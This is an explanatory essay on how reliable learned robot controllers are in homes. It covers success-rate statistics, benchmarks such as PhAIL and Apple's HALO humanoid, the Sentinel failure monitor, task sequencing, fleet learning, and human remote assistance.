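Speed, force and distance suit written rules because sensors can measure them and a limit, such as 250 millimetres per second, can stay the same whether the robot is carrying soup or folding towels. For the rule "Don't bring a child a knife", an engineer could define h as the distance between the knife and the nearest child, minus a metre, and a filter would enforce that limit exactly. But another program, usually a trained network, must first recognise the knife and the child. If it mistakes the child for a large doll, the filter won't apply the limit to that child.

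China is considering binding rules on robots' conduct as well as their physical safety. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that the industry ministry said on 2 December 2026 it would seek comments on a proposed mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. Some of the proposal's terms would be easy to check, such as giving each robot a unique identifier and erasing its data when its owner scraps it. Another term would forbid robots to encourage emotional dependence, and somebody would have to judge compliance from conversations and their effects.

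The physical limits also place almost no restriction on which task the robot does. A robot could cross the kitchen at 0.2 metres per second, keep every contact force below its limit, and throw away its owner's dinner. To prevent that, the system that chooses the robot's actions has to recognise what the food is and what the owner wants. In the newest robots, that system is usually a learned model.

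## How reliable learned controllers are in unfamiliar places

A learned policy outputs some movement in every situation, even ones no engineer foresaw. This is its main attraction in an open-ended environment, but the robot may also keep moving without hesitation when the policy has no suitable action to output. Supporters of learning point to robots that work in rooms where they were not trained. Sceptics reply that doing a task once is far easier than doing it every day for years. To judge between these views, we need to know what a success rate implies about reliability in daily use.

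### From one step to a year of housework

Suppose a job has 30 steps, all of which must succeed, and each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. If each step has a 97% chance of success, the robot finishes 0.97³⁰, or about 40%, of its jobs. At 99% per step it finishes 74%, and at 99.9% it finishes 97%. To finish 99% of its jobs, it could fail at only about one step in 3,000.

An owner who asks for ten jobs a day would ask for 3,650 in a year.

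| Success rate per job | Failures in a year | Trials without a failure needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | About 330 | 32 |
| 99% | About 37 | About 300 |
| 99.9% | About 4 | About 3,000 |
| 99.99% | Fewer than 1 | About 30,000 |

The last column assumes that testers want 95% confidence. If trials are independent and the failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers find the p that makes this chance 5%. After 300 trials without a failure, p could still be about 1%.

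Real tests are usually much shorter. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid that opened a laboratory door 32 times in a row in about five minutes, with an operator present. The testers stopped there, so the robot might have continued for much longer, but the result is also compatible with a failure rate as high as 9%. That limit applies only to the same door under the same conditions, and more trials on that door would not show how reliably the robot could open the different doors in a home.

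### Too few trials and no clock

Arkhangelskiy (*PhAIL*, 2026) reports that 13 recent papers on vision-language-action models most often used 10 to 20 attempts per condition, and that none gave a confidence interval. If a policy succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Arkhangelskiy estimates that confirming a difference of five percentage points between two policies' success rates by counting successes takes 600 to 1,500 paired attempts per object.

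A success rate also depends on the time limit. A robot that always needs 40 seconds to move a spoon will fail every trial with a 30-second limit but none with a 60-second limit. PhAIL, a benchmark that Positronic Robotics runs on a real robot arm, therefore records how long each operation takes. If the robot does something it cannot undo, such as dropping a battery outside its work area, PhAIL counts the operation as taking infinitely long.

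PhAIL turns these times into one score by capping each at 240 seconds and dividing the human average by the robot's. Suppose a robot moves one item in 20 seconds and another in 40, then loses a third item, which counts as 240 seconds. Its average time is (20 + 40 + 240)/3 = 100 seconds. If a person averages 15 seconds, the robot scores 15%. The person controls the same arm remotely, so the comparison does not penalise the policy for a slow arm or a clumsy gripper.

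Four publicly available policies, trained on wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries, moved those objects from one bin to another. The best policy took about seven times as long per operation as a person. The scores of π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 were too close to rank. ACT scored lower than both, but it was the most likely of the four to beat a human's time on a given operation. It was apparently quick on some operations and very slow or unsuccessful on others, which might suit a warehouse that can discard failed attempts better than a kitchen.

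The bins, the arm and the objects were familiar to these policies, so PhAIL measures reliability under fairly easy conditions. A robot in a home would also have to deal with a new room.

### New rooms, familiar tasks

Apple ran the best-documented recent test in new rooms. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, HALO, a layered controller for a Unitree G1 humanoid. A vision-language model chooses the next subtask about every two seconds. A second network plans five seconds of whole-body movement about three times a second. A third uses a depth camera and joint measurements to carry out the plan, sending 50 commands a second. All the layers run on the robot's onboard computers.

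HALO's training used about 300 hours of movement generated in 1,000 simulated rooms and included no real homes. The team then tested the robot in six real environments that nobody had scanned for it. It made ten attempts at each of six tasks in each environment, or 360 in all.

| Task | Success in unseen simulated rooms | Success in unseen real environments |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to a named object | 98% | 92% |
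| Sit on a chair | 84% | 85% |
| Sidestep through a half-open door | 91% | 93% |
| Crouch under an obstacle | 95% | 100% |
| Crawl under an obstacle | 84% | 90% |
| Push a box | 93% | 88% |
| **Average** | **91%** | **91%** |

This is strong evidence that whole-body skills can transfer from simulation to real rooms. With 360 trials, the statistical error in the average is about three percentage points, but that applies only to the six environments the team chose. A buyer who wants to predict how the robot would do in a seventh has a sample size closer to six than to 360. Even if the team had picked the six at random and the robot had worked perfectly in all of them, it could still fail in up to 39% of such places.

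The tasks also cover little of what a household robot would have to do. Pushing counts as a success if the box moves 30 centimetres, and none of the tasks needs fingers. HALO was trained on only ten different instructions, and a person has to write the prompt and specify the key poses for each new physical skill. π0.5 did more varied housework in unfamiliar homes, but Black and colleagues gave it partial credit for unfinished tasks, so its scores cannot be compared with HALO's.

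Apple's team also tested how the number of different training rooms affected success. A version trained in one simulated room sat down successfully in unseen simulated rooms 43% of the time. Training in ten rooms raised this to 64%, 100 rooms to 81%, and 1,000 rooms to only 84%. More rooms from the same generator would probably add little, so the remaining failures need a different fix.

### New tasks

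Success rates are much lower when the task is new. The Chinese company X Square Robot reported in November 2026 that its model WALL-OSS-1.0 completed 55.1% of 312 tasks with real robots. The tests were zero-shot, meaning that the model had received general training but no demonstrations of these tasks. Some involved unfamiliar objects, tools or the coordination of two arms. Exame (2026) points out that the figure comes from the manufacturer and is not the probability that the robot will succeed at whatever an owner asks. A different set of tasks could have produced a very different figure.

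LiberAI's (2026) test of its own model, Liber-0, shows how strongly the choice of tasks affects the result. The company had GPT-6 propose 60 tasks, and Liber-0 attempted each one ten times without having been trained on robot demonstrations of that task.

| Group of 20 tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 63.5% |
| Other handling of objects | 34.0% |
| Harder tasks, including long sequences | 10.5% |
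| **All 60 tasks** | **36.0%** |

LiberAI could have announced 63.5% if it had tested only the first group, and it did well to publish the results for all three. Another company's model proposed the tasks, which made it harder to select ones that suited Liber-0, although LiberAI still ran the trials itself.

Both robots completed tasks that nobody had demonstrated to them, which supports the claim that learning extends beyond what engineers have written down. But the results do not justify leaving either robot alone with an unfamiliar job, since a robot with a 10.5% success rate fails about nine times in ten.

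### Small changes with large effects

A learned policy may fail in a place that looks familiar to a person. In the Stanford University doctoral thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) notes that VLAs remain highly sensitive to lighting, the shape and position of objects, the surrounding scene and the wording of instructions. They may also depend on some irrelevant feature of the training scenes. Designers may be unable to predict which change will cause a failure.

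Testers can measure this sensitivity by changing one condition at a time. In one such test on the PhAIL robot, GR00T's performance fell by 22 percentage points when something blocked a camera's view, according to *Nebius Build Berlin*, a set of slides Positronic presented in April 2026. In a kitchen, a raised arm or an open cupboard door could do the same.

Apple's team found several less obvious cases while developing HALO. An early version of the balance controller, trained only on rigid floors, worked well on wood, tile and cement. On thick carpet, the robot's feet sank one or two centimetres. The controller responded as if the robot were starting to fall, so the robot kept shuffling its feet and sometimes caught a toe when turning. Someone had to notice the problem before the team could solve it by training the controller on floors of varying softness.

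The training data for following a person caused another problem because it contained only one simulated human. When the team also trained HALO's image-processing network on that data, the robot reacted faster but followed only people who looked like the simulated one. When the team left the network unchanged, the robot followed many different people, because the network had already learned from web data what people look like. Adding varied simulated people to the training data restored this ability. Hu and colleagues at Apple say they did not study this systematically, but it is an example of extra training making a policy better in familiar conditions and worse in unfamiliar ones.

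The same extra training taught the network to ignore instructions, because a chair in the image usually meant that the command was to sit. The team fixed this by replacing 30% of the training images with black frames, which forced the network to use the instructions.

Engineers could respond to these failures by adding carpets, different people and blocked cameras to their tests, but a robot can pass a test of every known change and still fail on an unknown one. Deciding what to test is therefore hard for the same reason that listing a kitchen's situations is hard.

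### Why training scores are a poor guide

A policy that makes few errors on recorded demonstrations can still be unreliable on a robot. The imitation objective measures only how closely the policy matches the demonstrator, and small errors can grow once the robot acts by itself. Agia makes the related point that systems that check one input and output at a time do not fully capture failures built up from several connected errors.

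Two policies with the same training error can behave differently. One might make small errors that cancel out, while the other always reaches slightly to the left and eventually knocks over a glass. A policy can also have a high error without being bad at the task, for instance if it passes a vase on the right where the demonstrator passed it on the left.

Apple's team trained HALO's balance controller by trial and error and found that its total simulated reward was only weakly related to how stable the real robot was. The penalty for abrupt changes in the commands was a much better guide to stability. When that penalty was too small, rapid commands interacted with friction and delay in the real motors and made the ankles and wrists vibrate.

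Agia argues that no amount of training data will remove the need for safeguards during use, because a deployed robot will eventually meet a situation that its training did not prepare it for. That seems right for an open-ended environment, though few owners would mind if their robot dropped a sponge once every ten years. The argument for safeguards becomes strong when failures are frequent or harmful, and the results above suggest that they are still frequent.

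### Detecting a failure while the robot works

Agia's first safeguard is Sentinel, a monitor that runs alongside a policy and raises an alarm when the policy seems to be failing. Its designers give it a description of the task and a set of successful runs, but don't need examples of failure. It checks for two kinds of problems.

The first is erratic behaviour. Many policies, like π0.7, plan a sequence of movements but carry out only part of it before planning again. If a policy plans 16 steps and carries out eight, the old and new plans overlap for eight steps. Sentinel compares the ranges of movements that the policy considered likely for those steps when it made each plan. If the policy first strongly favoured passing a vase on the left and then strongly favours the right, the two ranges differ sharply, and the hand may be about to hit the vase. Sentinel uses the successful runs to set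 how much change is normal, and raises the alarm when the change is larger.

A policy can also fail while behaving consistently. A robot that stands in front of a drawer and repeatedly plans to stay there will pass the first check, so Sentinel also gives a VLM a video of the robot and asks whether it is making progress on the task. The VLM can be slower than the first check because a stalled robot seldom needs help within a fraction of a second.

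Agia reports that the two checks together detected more than 97% of failures in tests that included simulated tasks and a real robot pushing in a chair. The policies were all of one type, which generates movements from noise much as π0.5 does, and each test used a known task. It is not yet known whether the monitor would do as well for a robot with thousands of possible tasks.

A failure monitor is useful only if most of its alarms are correct. Suppose a robot takes 1,000 steps and fails at 30 of them. A monitor that detects 97% of failures catches 29. If it also raises a false alarm on 5% of the successful steps, it produces about 49 false alarms, and the owner will soon learn to ignore it.

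A good monitor could still make long jobs far more reliable. The next table applies the 97% detection rate to the earlier 30-step job, assuming the robot retries once after each detected failure and the retry has the same 97% chance of success.

| Arrangement | Success per step | Success over 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 97.0% | 40% |
| Retries, if half of failures are recoverable | 98.4% | 62% |
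| Retries, if all failures are recoverable | 99.8% | 95% |

As with DAgger, the gain depends on whether the robot can recover from its mistakes. The calculation also assumes that each retry is independent of earlier attempts, which is wrong if the robot misjudges the same unusual handle the same way every time.

Sentinel estimates whether a robot's task is going badly but does not decide what the robot should do next. Unlike the monitors used in runtime assurance, it offers no proof and has no backup controller. The two kinds of monitor can work together, with a written rule preventing collisions and a learned monitor checking whether the robot is wasting time.

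### When each step works and the sequence fails

Failures can start in the plan, the movement, or the handover from one step to the next. HALO's results separate handover failures from the other two kinds. HALO also tested the robot on short sequences of its skills. If the steps were independent, the success rate of a sequence would equal the product of the rates for its steps.

| Sequence | Product of single-task rates in simulation | Actual rate in simulation | Actual rate in one real environment |
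|---|---|---|---|
| Door, then walk to an object | 89% | 71% | 10 of 10 |
| Crouch, then sit | 80% | 73% | 6 of 10 |
| Crouch, walk to a box, then push it | 87% | 64% | 5 of 10 |

All three sequences did worse in simulation than the product predicts. In three of the five real failures at the last sequence, the robot ended its crouch with its head turned away from the box, never brought the box into view, and went after other things. In two attempts at the second sequence, the crouch left the robot facing a sofa, and it tried to sit there instead of on the chair. The VLM had put the steps in the right order and the robot could do each of them, but the first step left it in a bad position to start the next.

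After each look at the scene, HALO's VLM could respond to trouble by repeating a step, inserting another, rewriting the plan or asking the operator. But the robot had skills such as walking, sitting, crouching and pushing, and none for turning round to search for something. Even if the VLM had detected the problem, it would have had no suitable action to insert. The team suggests adding such recovery skills.

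Agia proposes choosing each movement with the later ones in mind. His method, STAP, estimates the chance that a whole sequence will succeed by combining learned estimates for each step. Suppose a robot has a 95% chance of gripping a plate by the near edge, but then only a 50% chance of fitting it into the dishwasher rack. If it grips the side instead, each step has a 90% chance of success. The near-edge grip is more likely to succeed by itself, but the side grip gives an 81% chance of completing both steps, compared with 47.5%. A second system, Text2Motion, uses a language model to propose sequences, then uses similar estimates to reject those the robot is unlikely to complete.

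The kind of failure determines which part of the controller needs work.

| Where the failure starts | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The planner moves on after a false report of success, as in the DeepMind study | A better check that the step is complete |
| Execution | HALO's feet sink into a carpet and it keeps shuffling | Training on soft floors |
| Between steps | HALO finishes crouching with the box out of view | A search skill, or a different way of finishing the crouch |

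A single policy has no explicit handover, but it can still put the robot in a bad position. Engineers then have to infer the cause from the network's behaviour. Agia's third tool, CUPID, estimates how much each training demonstration contributed to later successes and failures. Engineers can use these estimates to remove demonstrations that led to bad behaviour, but only after the policy has failed.

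### Practice on the job

A robot can also become reliable at a task by practising it. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a group of robots packaged phones and learned from their shared experience. After ordinary supervised training, the policy succeeded in 2 of 120 test attempts.

| Robots sharing experience | Successes in 120 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 85 | 70.8% |
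| 16 | 104 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 111 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 114 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 118 | 98.3% |

A multi-robot version of DAgger reached 67.5% with 16 robots, so how the robots learned from experience mattered, as well as how many there were. This is some of the best evidence that learning can make robots reliable. But with two failures in 120 attempts, the true failure rate could still be about 5%.

Packaging phones also suits practice unusually well because the job is repetitive. A fleet of household robots would collect experience from many kitchens, but each unusual event might happen in only one of them. Owners would also have to tolerate the failures that the robots learn from. Similarly, according to Exame, X Square gave WALL-OSS-1.0 extra training to handle a logistics customer's parcels, but not for the 312 test tasks.

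### People as the fallback

Until robots can recover by themselves, companies can have people step in. X Square has sent cleaning robots into Chinese homes alongside human workers. Bamboo Works' *X Square Robot's new model tackles home-based robot challenges* reports that the company plans to start placing robots in ordinary households within 35 days and expects human intervention to decline over time. The article calls the schedule aggressive for an industry where commercial use has repeatedly lagged behind technical progress.

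How often a robot needs help matters as much as how often it succeeds. *Nebius Build Berlin* gives a figure of about four minutes between human assists on PhAIL's picking task, which would mean about 120 assists in eight hours of operation. If each assist took 30 seconds and no two robots ever needed help at once, one remote operator could look after nine robots. With an hour between assists, the same operator could look after about 120. A company can therefore save a lot by improving a robot that is still far from working alone.

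In the same slides, the best model reaches 5% of human throughput, lower than the roughly one-seventh implied by Arkhangelskiy's timings. Both figures could be correct, because throughput in daily use also depends on time spent on resets, recovery and human help, which Arkhangelskiy's measure leaves out.

A human fallback also makes success rates harder to interpret. If a person takes over twice while the robot clears a table, a company could still count the job as a success. A buyer would need to know how many jobs the robot finished alone, how often it asked for help, and how often it failed without asking. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) warn that a robot's performance on a task that looks solved in a demonstration may still be brittle in deployment.

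Remote help works only when the robot detects the problem and can wait for an operator. A wheeled robot that cannot open a drawer can stop and call someone. A humanoid that trips on the stairs will have fallen before an operator sees the camera image. A robot that mistakes bleach for washing-up liquid will not call anyone, because it has not detected a problem.
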